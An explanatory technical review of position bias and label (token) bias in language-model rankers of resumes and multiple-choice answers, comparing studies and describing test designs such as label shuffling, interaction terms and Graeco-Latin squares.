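Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It favoured the candidate listed first in Rozado's experiment, but in *Fragile Preferences* it did so only with the best resumes. These results are consistent if Rozado's CVs were strong, which is likely because the sample prompt specifies realistic qualifications and achievements and does not specify a weak candidate. However, the two studies' prompts also differed, as only Rozado's included a job description.

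The models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured last place even among resumes with extra qualifications. Many of the study's other resumes met only the basic requirements or fell short of them, but quality could also explain this last-place preference only if those models switch to first place at a still higher level of qualification.

### A small effect when quality varies

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mainly studied whether the models treat applicants differently by race or gender, but they also measured the effect of list order. In each prompt, they gave the model four applications and asked it to assign each a priority rank from 1 to 4, with ties allowed.

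The result for order comes from lists of four applications, one from each of four quality levels, with different applicant names. The researchers balanced the lists so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. This kept stronger applications, or those from any one group, from appearing first more often than others.

First-listed candidates gained an average of 0.11 positions (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one list out of nine. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged this over the five models, so one or more models could favour a different listing position.

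They also compared this effect with the demographic effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ranks vary. The effect of first place was 0.094, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. These figures combine hiring with consumer lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care), so they don't describe job applications alone.

Although the measured position effect is nearly twice the largest demographic effect, the study does not establish that it is larger. The difference is 0.045, and its 95% interval runs from −0.167 to 0.057, which includes zero. The interval extends so far below zero partly because the comparison uses the largest of 12 demographic effects, and random variation tends to raise that maximum when the researchers resample their data. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude only that the position effect is comparable to or larger than any demographic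 effect they measured.

*Fragile Preferences* provides stronger evidence that order outweighs gender, as the difference was significant for all three models. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position in 93.6% of same-gender pairs and 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs.

Rozado's result is also much larger than the one for the five newer models. If the first-listed of two candidates is chosen 63.5% of the time, the gap between their average ranks is 0.27 positions, or about 0.54 standard deviations. Newer models may be less biased, but the lists also differed. Order has less effect on the ranking when four applications come from four quality levels, because their content differs more.

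### When the model may declare a tie

Yin and colleagues required the model to name a candidate, and Rozado counted a refusal to choose as an invalid answer. When two resumes are equal, such a rule excludes the correct response, which is that neither is better. Similarly, if a model must rank four copies of one application, any strict order is arbitrary. If it returns 1, 2, 3, 4 each time, its answers reflect only the order of the list.

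For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran did not force the models to rank identical applications. When ties were an option, all five models tied every list that showed one application under four names, and every list in which the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby or neighbourhood. They never tied the lists in which the applications differed in quality. The study therefore has no position effect to report for identical applications, because the models ranked all four equally.

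The models may have given these ties because they recognised that the applications were equal, or because they recognised a fairness test and answered cautiously. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. This was equally true of lists that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

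Some models often fail to declare a tie even when two texts are identical. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models judge answers to general questions, and 4,000 of the comparisons paired an answer with itself. Qwen3.5-9B declared a tie in 99.6% of these and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 95.8%, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 42.3% and otherwise tended to choose the answer shown first.

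A model that usually rates identical texts as tied can still show position bias when the texts differ. Gondara and colleagues also showed models 500 pairs of answers in both orders, and most pairs contained two different answers. Averaging the two verdicts on each pair cancels any preference for one of the answers and leaves only the preference for a position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which had tied almost every identical pair, favored the answer shown second, and Nemotron-3-Nano again favored the one shown first. An employer that tested a system only with duplicate resumes could miss this kind of bias.

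Real applicants with equal qualifications describe them in different words, and the models that Castleman and colleagues tested were much less consistent when resumes differed in this way. The researchers copied a resume, reworded it without changing the qualifications, and added cues to the applicants' race and gender. Because the qualifications were equal, the correct response was to abstain from choosing. For software engineering jobs, abstention rates ranged from 18% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 abstained on 98% of these pairs, but on only 84% of pairs for nurse practitioner jobs.

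The designs differ in several ways that could explain the contrast with the 100% tie rate.

| | Vohra and Ravikiran | Castleman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Text of equal applications | Identical except for the name or a minor detail | Reworded, with the same qualifications |
| Demographic cues | Names | Names, or awards and memberships |
| Instruction | Equal ranks are permitted | Abstain if the two are equally qualified |
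| Answer | Ranks only | A short justification, then the choice |
| Models | Five from 2026 | Nine from 2024 and 2025 |

The instruction is unlikely to be the cause, because telling a model to abstain should produce more ties than merely allowing it to. The rewording is a more likely cause, because it creates many small differences that a model can base a choice on, and identical resumes have none. Some models wrote that the candidates were equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. Asking for a justification before the choice may have encouraged such reasons. The newer models may also be better at the task, but nobody has tested them on the reworded pairs.

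Abstention also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their prompt without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. Another rephrasing lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 95% to 72%.

Frequent abstention does not prove that a model recognises equal candidates. A model that abstains on most pairs will look fair when the candidates are equal, but it will be of little use when one is better. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal software engineering pairs, but also on 26% of the pairs in which one candidate was better. With real resumes from an online forum, which the researchers edited to control the qualifications, those rates were 98% and 57%.

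It is also unclear why a model picked one of two equal candidates when it did choose. Castleman and colleagues do not report how often models chose the candidate in each position, so order, wording and the demographic cues could all have affected the choice.

Whether a tie is a good answer therefore depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats ties between equivalent answers as a sign that bias was suppressed, and ties between answers with a moderate quality gap as a loss of the ability to tell them apart. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models comparing search results declared more ties as the difference in relevance became harder to see, but they seldom picked the worse result. When two candidates are close, a tie could mean either that they are equal or that the model missed a difference.

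Forcing a choice can recover some of the missed differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that a model had scored equally when it saw them one at a time, although a reference judgement preferred one. When the model compared the answers directly, it picked a side 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.1% for large differences but only 66.3% for small ones, where guessing would give 50%. Forcing a choice between close candidates therefore adds some information about quality but also many errors, and position bias can determine which candidates those errors favour.

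Input order can still affect the ranking when ties are allowed, if the hiring system has to display a single list. The software must then put one tied candidate above another, and if it keeps the input order, the candidate listed first ranks higher even though the model rated them equally. Gondara and colleagues break ties at random when selecting answers, which at least gives each tied option the same chance.

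## Token bias, the preference for certain labels

A plain position sweep ties each label to a place, so to measure a label's effect, an experimenter has to leave the resume where it is and change only its letter. Suppose the sales manager's resume is second in a list of four, under the label B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.30. The experimenter swaps the letters B and D, so that the labels run A, D, C, B, and submits the same resumes in the same order. If the model gives D, now the manager's label, a probability of only 0.22, the change of letters has lowered the manager's probability by 0.08.

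One such loss could be a quirk of that list. Token bias is a difference that recurs whatever resume the label stands for. Let $\bar P(d,q)$ be the average probability of the label *d* over many lists in which it stands for the resume at place *q*. If the resumes stay the same and only the labels change, a ranker without token bias satisfies

$$\bar P(d,q)=\bar P(d',q)$$

for any two labels *d* and *d′*. The swap above is not a perfect test, because the fourth resume changed its label too. The next section describes how Du and Liu avoid this problem.

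The concept of token bias comes from research on multiple-choice questions. When a model's answers changed with the order of the options, earlier studies mostly attributed the change to position. In one of them, GPT-4 compared the answers of two chatbots and favoured "Assistant 1", but it was unclear whether this was because of the number or because that answer came first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*.

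### Removing and shuffling the letters

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families on questions from ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They counted the letter with the highest first-token probability as the answer for the open-weight models, and the first token written as the answer for GPT-3.5-turbo.

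"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" begins with a multiple-choice version of a position sweep, moving the right answer to each option in turn. Llama-30B answered 53.1% of the MMLU questions correctly in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the right answer at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). As in a sweep of resumes, the label and position changed together, so these results alone can't separate the effect of one from the other.

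To measure the imbalance, the researchers calculated the model's recall for each letter, meaning the share of questions it answered correctly when that letter was the right answer. They then took the standard deviation of these recalls, which is zero when they are all equal. Recalls of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, have a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points.

Two changes to the prompt help separate a preference for letters from a preference for places. The first shuffles the letters, for example to B, D, A, C from top to bottom, so that each letter can appear at any place. An imbalance between letters should then persist only if the model favours letters. The second removes the letters and has the model answer with the text of an option. An imbalance between places should then persist only if the model favours places. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, with three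 other sets of labels for comparison.

| Labels | MMLU imbalance | ARC imbalance | MMLU accuracy (%) | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 84.9 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0 | 83.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 82.4 |

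The imbalance hardly changed when the letters were out of order and almost vanished without them, as expected from token bias. Zheng and colleagues concluded that labels are its main cause and that position bias is weaker and varies irregularly between models and tasks.

The evidence is strong for GPT-3.5-turbo but weaker for the other models. Across all 20 models, removing the letters roughly halved the average imbalance on MMLU, from 12.4 points to about 6.0. Llama-30B's imbalance fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its position bias and token bias had partly cancelled each other out. The researchers tabulate the shuffling test only for GPT-3.5-turbo.

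Removing the letters also changed how the researchers scored the open-weight models' answers. With no letters to compare, they used the probability of each option's whole text, adjusted for length. This change may account for some of the fall in imbalance, and it also lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3.5-turbo's results do not have this problem because it wrote its answers both with and without letters.

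The test also assumes that position bias stays the same when the letters are removed. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that models writing their own multiple-choice questions put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result suggests that labels can weaken a preference for the first position as well as add a bias of their own.

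The favoured letter differs between models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with right answers split equally among the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the explanation that models favour letters that are common in text, as A may be compared with D. Letter frequency cannot fully explain the preference, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favourite among models of different sizes trained on the same data. An employer therefore cannot assume that a new version of a model will favour the same label as the old one.

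### Newer models depend more on position

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still cites Zheng and colleagues as showing that token bias is stronger than position bias, but tests on newer models suggest the opposite.

*Prism-1* (2026) changed letters and places separately in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, two small open-weight models, and counted how many answers changed.

| What changes | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
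|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| Places only; each option keeps its letter | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Both, as in an ordinary shuffle | 20.0% | 11.9% |

Position had a larger effect than letters in both models, though only slightly larger in Gemma. Fine-tuning on questions in random order reduced both effects but removed neither. Afterwards, changing only the letters altered 3.8% of answers in one model and 5.4% in the other, and changing only the positions altered 6.8% and 8.4%. These figures measure instability, which is broader than token bias. An answer can change because the model favours a particular letter or because it handles letters out of alphabetical order poorly.

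Zheng and colleagues' account implies that a preference belonging to the labels should shift when the labels change. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this prediction on legal questions and found that the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second". But the models had to choose without seeing the question, so they had little to go on except the options and their arrangement. The result may not hold where a model can work out the answer.

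The combined effect of label and place is now small in some large models, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through all four places on MMLU, keeping the letters in their usual order so that the answer's label changed with its place. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst place was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. With the same reasoning prompt in Chinese, the language of the HRT resumes, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points. Recruiters who work in another language therefore can't rely on a small gap measured in English.

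With longer lists, an answer can change even when the leading options keep their letters and places. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options. The model gave most of these options almost no probability when it judged them one at a time. Rearranging only these weak options changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, about as many as rearranging the leading options did. If the same happens with resumes, a strong applicant's rank could depend on the order of applicants who have no chance of getting the job, and neither token bias nor position bias as defined here would explain that.

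The newer results confirm that labels affect answers, but not that labels matter more than positions. These results all come from questions with options far shorter than a resume.

### Why resumes need labels

Zheng and colleagues' more telling test was to remove the labels. This test cannot be used for hiring because resumes are too long for the model to write out as an answer. Du and Liu therefore call the use of IDs "unavoidable".

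Scoring the full text of each resume, as the researchers did with the options for open-weight models, would not help much either. The resumes are already in the prompt, so after the first few words the model could predict most of the remaining text by copying. The score would probably depend more on how easily the model can copy a resume than on how well the applicant fits the job.

A ranker could answer with the applicants' names, but the names would then also be labels, and models can favour some names over others. Shuffling the labels is still possible and doesn't make the answer longer.

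### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Most of the original study's figures for token bias come from first-token probabilities, which may not match what the model then writes. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in four chat models on MMLU. They told each model to reply with a single letter, recorded which letter had the highest first-token probability, and let the model write its answer. A classifier they had trained on hand-labelled examples then identified the choice in the text.

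The first-token choice and the written answer disagreed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B, 35.3% for Llama 2 13B, 51.4% for Llama 2 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. This was partly because Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the first token was not a letter. Reading a later token instead made the results only slightly more stable. For Gemma, the first-token method was 30.2% accurate, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the written answers were 50.8% accurate.

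Written answers also depended less on the order of the options. Wang and colleagues shuffled the option texts repeatedly and measured the entropy of each model's choices, which is 0 if the choice never changes and 2 if the model picks all four options equally often. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones, and Llama 2 7B's was 1.04 and 0.68. Mistral, whose first-token and written answers usually agreed, had an entropy of 0.52 for both.

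The readout can inflate the measured bias considerably, but it does not create all of it. The written answers still changed with the order, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed token bias in the answers it wrote. Some of the stability of written answers is misleading. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions about moral scenarios, so its recalls were perfectly balanced only because they were zero for every letter.

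How much this matters for hiring depends on how the system obtains its ranking. If the model writes out an ordered list of IDs, the objection does not apply, because the system already uses the written answer. That answer still consists of labels, though, so token bias can affect each one.

The objection applies fully when a system uses first-token scoring with a general-purpose chat model, as was done with ChatGLM3-6B, whose listwise rankings were barely better than chance. Some of its apparent bias and poor accuracy may come from reading the wrong token. Researchers could measure how much by having the same model write out its rankings.

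The objection that first-token scores may not match what the model would write is much weaker for Du and Liu's fine-tuned rankers. Their training raises the first-token probability of the matched resume's label, which is the same score the system uses to rank. Any token bias left in that score is a property of the ranker. In any system that ranks by first-token scores, bias in those scores affects applicants even if the model would have written a different answer.

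### Preferences for names

Labels are arbitrary, so software can give an applicant a different one each time, but the applicant's name stays the same. If a model favours certain names, reordering or relabelling the list will not help, but hiding the names would.

Yin and colleagues found a preference for certain names in the experiment that compared resumes of similar quality. They gave 30 fictional applicants common white American names to avoid cues to race or ethnicity. In the groups of three, each name appeared 96 times and would have won about 32 times if names had no effect. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. GPT-4o-mini chose the names almost equally often, and Llama 3 8B fell between the two.

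The researchers did not pair every name with every resume in a group, so differences between the resumes could have contributed to these totals. The two-candidate tests controlled for this by pairing each name with each resume in both orders. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials, or 64%. Yin and colleagues singled out this pair after seeing the results for all the names, but the preference would remain significant after a correction for all 12 same-gender pairs.

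The preference is harder to interpret because the prompt required Claude 3 Haiku to answer with a name, so the name also served as the candidate's ID. The model may have rated Christopher Taylor's resume more favourably, or it may have been more likely to output that name regardless of the resume. Only the first effect would carry over to a ranker that answers with letters.

In one version of his experiment with 22 models, Rozado replaced each man's name with "Candidate A" and each woman's with "Candidate B", and showed the models every pair of CVs twice, swapping the candidates' positions the second time. They chose Candidate A in 52.3% of decisions. Twelve models significantly favoured A, two favoured B, and the other eight had no significant preference.

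Rozado's experiment is direct evidence of token bias in hiring. The preference for A is unlikely to come from better CVs, because neither group won more often when Rozado alternated the labels between the CVs that had carried men's and women's names. It also doesn't come from how the choices were read, because the models wrote out their decisions at length and a second model extracted the choice. The effect is small, however. The label moved the result 2.3 percentage points from an even split, compared with 13.5 points for first place in the version with names. This average understates the effect in individual models, because some prefer A and others prefer B, and these preferences partly cancel.

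Rozado suggests that the models may favour A because the letters imply an order, and proposes testing labels that have no order. Zheng and colleagues tried other labels, such as numbers and lower-case letters, but these all imply an order too, so their results do not test this idea.

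## Measuring position bias and token bias separately

A plain position sweep changes a resume's label along with its position, and multiple-choice tests often have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* reports that some models tended to avoid option D, but acknowledges that its test does not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated position bias from token bias by asking each question in its normal layout and then again with one of three changes. They reversed only the letters, reversed the options together with their letters, or reversed only the options. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed for two Llama 2 models on Winogrande, a test with two options per question.

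| Change | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed, options stay in place | 4.3% | 88.7% |
| Options reversed, each keeps its letter | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| Options reversed, letters stay in order | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Reversing the options while keeping the letters in their normal order, as an ordinary reshuffle does, changed nearly every answer in both models. The other two changes showed that the 7B model chose almost entirely by position and the 13B model almost entirely by letter. Both were right less than half the time, so they made little use of the content. Stronger models gave less extreme results. Across three commercial models of the time, each tested on six benchmarks, moving the options changed more answers than moving the letters in 17 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs.

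Switching to another kind of label does not separate position bias from token bias. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) describes a correction for position bias that still improved rankings of search results when letters replaced numbers as labels. The paper concludes that the bias does not depend on particular labels. But if the letters also ran in order, the first document still had the first label, so a preference for the first label in any sequence would have remained.

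Reversing the labels is a better check. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 candidates and found that models still favoured early places when the numbering ran backwards, so their preference came mainly from the order. However, a reversal tries at most one new label at each place, so it cannot show the effect of every label at every place. In a list of 15 resumes labelled A to O, the eighth would be H both times.

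### Averaging over every order and every labelling

The ideal measurement would combine every order of the resumes with every assignment of labels. For a posting *g*, let $P_q(g,\lambda,\pi)$ be the probability the model gives to the label at place *q* when the resumes are in order λ and the labels in order π. Du and Liu define the preference for a place as the average

$$\mathrm{Pref}(q)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{g\in T}\frac{1}{(N!)^2}\sum_{\lambda}\sum_{\pi}P_q(g,\lambda,\pi)$$

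where *T* is the set of test lists and *N* the number of candidates. Every resume and every label appears at each place equally often, so differences between resumes and between labels cancel out. With first-token scoring, the label probabilities add up to 1, and a ranker without position bias would average exactly 1/*N* at every place, even if it strongly preferred the letter A.

The preference for a label is measured similarly. The experimenter gives one resume the tested label and the others labels from a separate reference set, then averages the tested label's probability over all orders and assignments. A ranker that treats all labels alike would again average 1/*N*, because each resume gets the tested label equally often.

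Three candidates have 6 orders and 6 label assignments, so the full average takes 36 prompts per list. Fifteen candidates have 1.3 trillion (15!) orders and as many label assignments, so the full average takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> prompts. Even with the labels in a single fixed order, a system that processed a thousand prompts per second would need 41 years for one list. Du and Liu therefore estimate each average from a small selection of arrangements.

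### Shuffling the labels to measure position bias

To estimate position bias, Du and Liu shorten both sums. They use only the 15 orders of a plain sweep and draw one random label assignment per job, $\pi_g$, instead of trying them all. With $\lambda_q$ as the order that puts the match at place *q*, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Pref}}(q)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{g\in T}P_q(g,\lambda_q,\pi_g)$$

Suppose there are three jobs with three candidates each, and the shuffled labels run A, B, C down the list for the first job, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third. If the matching candidate is at the top of all three lists, it is labeled A once, B once and C once. The same is true if it is second in all three lists, or third.

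A ranker that puts the match first if its label is A and second otherwise would have reciprocal ranks of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in a plain sweep, which looks like a preference for the first place. With the shuffled labels, it would average (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67, at every place, so the apparent position bias disappears. A ranker that favoured the first place itself would score 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in both tests.

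Real shuffles rarely balance the letters exactly. With Du and Liu's 100 lists, each letter should label the match at a given place about seven times, but the count is commonly off by two or three. If the letter A raised the match's reciprocal rank by 0.3, three extra lists with A would raise the average at that place by 0.009. Du and Liu ran the test five times and averaged the results, which reduces this error if they reshuffled the labels each time.

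### Changing one letter to measure token bias

In a normal list, changing one resume's label means swapping it with another resume's label. Du and Liu avoid this by giving the matching resume a capital letter and the other 14 resumes the lower-case letters a to n, always in the same order. When they replace A with D, nothing else in the prompt changes.

They then move the match and its letter through all 15 places. If $\pi_{d,q}$ is the labelling with the capital letter *d* at place *q*, the estimated preference for *d* is

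$$\widehat{\mathrm{Pref}}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{g\in T}P_q(g,\lambda_q,\pi_{d,q})$$

With three candidates, the test of A labels them A, a, b when the match is first; a, A, b when it is second; and a, b, A when it is third. Replacing A with B and then with C adds six more prompts. The imaginary ranker that favours A scores 1 in the three prompts with A and 0.5 in the other six, so A averages 1 while B and C average 0.5. For the ranker that favours the first place, each letter scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 across its three prompts, so all three letters average 0.67.

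Because the tested label always belongs to the match, a better rank for the match can indicate that the model prefers that label. Du and Liu therefore replace the probabilities in their formulas with accuracy, measured by MRR, so both tests can be run on closed models that return only text. However, they separated the two biases only in L3TR and L3TR-minus. GLM-4-Plus ranked matches lower when they were in the middle of the list, but without these tests it is unclear whether the cause was their position or the letters used as labels there.

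### What remained when the labels were shuffled

L3TR-minus still had a strong position bias with shuffled labels, but L3TR had almost none. For each ranker, the table gives the gap in MRR between its best and worst places and the standard deviation of MRR across the 15 places.

| Ranker | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| L3TR-minus | 0.2081 | 0.0780 |
| L3TR | 0.0140 | 0.0054 |

For L3TR-minus, the gap is more than a quarter of its average MRR on HRT, and an uneven mix of labels could produce only a small part of it. L3TR's gap is about a fifteenth as large. This is stronger evidence of stability than its nearly flat curve in the plain sweep, because position bias and token bias can't cancel each other out in every list when the labels are shuffled.

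The shuffle also changed which positions L3TR-minus favoured. When the first label was always A, it ranked matches well if they were listed first, but it lost that advantage when the labels varied. Du and Liu conclude that the advantage came mainly from the letter A.

The label test suggests a more complicated explanation. Du and Liu tried six of the 15 letters: A, D, G, J, M and O. L3TR-minus did best with A in first place, D in fourth and G in seventh, which are their places in the alphabet. If each letter's best place were random, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 3,375. Du and Liu attribute this pattern to L3TR in the text, but the figure captions show that it belongs to L3TR-minus. L3TR's accuracy varied only slightly with the letter or the place.

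A general preference for A would help the resume labelled A wherever it appeared, but in fourth place L3TR-minus did better with D than with A. Its advantage in first place therefore seems to have come from that place and the letter A together, so calling it a bias toward A is only partly right.

### When a label works best in one place

Statisticians call such a combined effect an interaction, meaning that the effect of a label depends on where it appears. Two separate averages may not show it at all. For example, a third imaginary ranker puts the match first when its letter is in alphabetical place and second otherwise. The table gives this ranker's scores on lists of three, along with those of the two earlier rankers.

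| The ranker puts the match first if | Plain sweep: places 1, 2, 3 | Shuffled labels: places 1, 2, 3 | Label test: letters A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is first in the list | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| its label is A | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| its label is in alphabetical place | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

The ranker that depends on alphabetical places looks perfect in the plain sweep and unbiased in both of the other tests. Its bias appears only in the scores for each pair of letter and place. If *m*(*d*,*q*) is the accuracy with letter *d* at place *q*, the interaction is

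$$I(d,q)=m(d,q)-\bar m(d)-\bar m(q)+\bar m$$

where the terms with bars are the averages for the letter, for the place and for all pairs. For this ranker, the interaction is 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 + 0.67, or 0.33, when the letter is in its alphabetical place, and −0.17 when it is not. Without an interaction, all the values would be zero.

Because of this interaction, an employer who shuffles the labels can make the model less accurate. Shuffling stops the same letter from always helping the first applicant, but if the model depends on letters being in their alphabetical places, it also moves most of them away from where they work best. In the example, average accuracy falls from 1 to 0.67.

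Some rankers of search results lose accuracy when the passages' identifiers are out of order. Na, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models*, tested RankZephyr, whose training had included shuffled passages. Shuffling the passages lowered its average NDCG@10 by only 0.4 points, from 65.5, and reversing them lowered it by 0.3. The identifiers apparently stayed in their normal sequence in both tests. With the passages left in place, shuffling the identifiers lowered the score by 3.7 points, and reversing them lowered it by 5.3.

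RankZephyr could therefore handle passages in any order but had trouble with identifiers out of sequence. This trouble could come from a preference for certain identifiers at certain places or from a general difficulty with unfamiliar layouts. FIRST, a ranker that uses first-token scoring, was more sensitive to the order of the passages than to the order of the identifiers. It lost 3.1 and 5.9 points when the passages changed order, and 2.1 and 2.7 when the identifiers did.

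*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to give the same answer when the options' positions and letters change together. On PreferenceBench, a benchmark for judging answers, the model's choices were 87.2% consistent under that kind of change, but only 62.8% consistent when the letters alone changed and 66.9% when the order changed but each option kept its letter. Training on ordinary reshuffles evidently made the model stable mainly in the kind of layout it was trained on.

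Any test that separates position from label has to break the alphabetical order of the labels, for example by giving the first resume the label D, and this may itself affect the model's rankings. Unlike L3TR, L3TR-minus had not seen labels in random combinations during training, so some of the bias it showed with shuffled labels may not occur in ordinary prompts, where the labels run in order.

The same difficulty makes the alphabetical pattern ambiguous. When the match is labelled D and placed fourth, the labels run a, b, c, D, d, e and so on, which is alphabetical apart from the capital. When it is placed tenth, the D interrupts the sequence between i and j. L3TR-minus may have linked the letter D with fourth place, or it may have done better whenever the list looked orderly. Du and Liu's label test cannot distinguish these explanations because the lower-case letters always stay in order.

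### How far the estimates can be trusted

A model may also favor the capital letter because it is the only one in the list, which would help the match with every letter tested. The comparison between A and D is still fair if both stand out equally, but their true difference could be hard to see if being the only capital is enough to put most matches first.

The full average would reveal this problem because it also includes trials where weak candidates get the tested label. If every capital letter then averaged well above 1/15, the model would be favouring capitals in general. Du and Liu give a capital only to the match, so a high score could come from the match's qualifications, the particular letter or the fact that it is a capital. A letter might also help strong resumes but not weak ones. Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position changed with the quality of the resumes, but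 nobody has tested whether the favoured letter does too.

Testing six letters is enough to find an alphabetical pattern, but it doesn't measure bias for or against the other nine. If the model chose one of those unusually often or rarely, that would help or hurt the applicant who received it in every ordinary list. Du and Liu also plot the results for each letter without giving the values, so readers cannot calculate the size of the interaction.

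Using accuracy to measure preference is a more general weakness. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in which every option appears once in every position. They proved that the unevenness of a model's choices among the letters equals the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order, multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to those questions alone. The overall figure is 0.04 if 40% of answers change and their unevenness is 0.1, but also if 10% change and their unevenness is 0.4.

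Differences in accuracy between letters depend in the same way on the share of answers that change. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and that share. An accurate model can therefore appear nearly unbiased because few of its answers are close enough for a preference to change them.

This matters for L3TR, whose test lists contain one matched resume and 14 drawn at random. Its range of 0.0140 across places could mean that it hardly favours any place, or that the other resumes are too weak for a moderate preference to affect the result. A list of similar sales managers might reveal a bias that these lists do not. However, L3TR's higher accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why its range is smaller than that of L3TR-minus. On HRT, L3TR fails to put the match first about 31% less often, while its range is 93% smaller.

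Removing the differences in merit measures preference more directly. *ABCD* (2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a set of questions and options made of random words, with a right answer chosen at random. A consistent preference on these questions must come from features such as the option letters or positions. The equivalent in hiring would be a list of identical resumes. But a model may rely on labels more when it has nothing to compare than when it ranks real applicants, so this test could supplement tests on matched resumes but not replace them.

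Averages over many lists can also hide unstable rankings. Suppose moving the match from first place to tenth lowers its rank from first to second in half the lists and raises it from second to first in the other half. The MRR is 0.75 at both places, even though every ranking has changed. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found in recommendation lists that the consistency of a model's rankings can diverge from both its accuracy and its average bias toward certain places. L3TR's small range shows that no place has a large advantage on average, but an individual applicant's rank may still depend on the order of the list.

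### A fuller test of places and labels

A fully crossed design would test the matching resume with every letter in every position. For 15 candidates, that is 225 combinations per list, or 22,500 prompts for 100 lists. Du and Liu's label test already covers 90 of these combinations, though with lower-case letters on the other resumes. The full set would show whether a ranker is most accurate when each of the 15 letters is in its alphabetical position, and how much accuracy drops when the letter is elsewhere.

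A balanced selection of arrangements would need far fewer prompts. The three prompts below form a Graeco-Latin square for a match and two rivals. Each person appears once in each position and once with each letter, and each letter appears once in each position.

| Prompt | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: match | B: rival 1 | C: rival 2 |
| 2 | B: rival 2 | C: match | A: rival 1 |
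| 3 | C: rival 1 | A: rival 2 | B: match |

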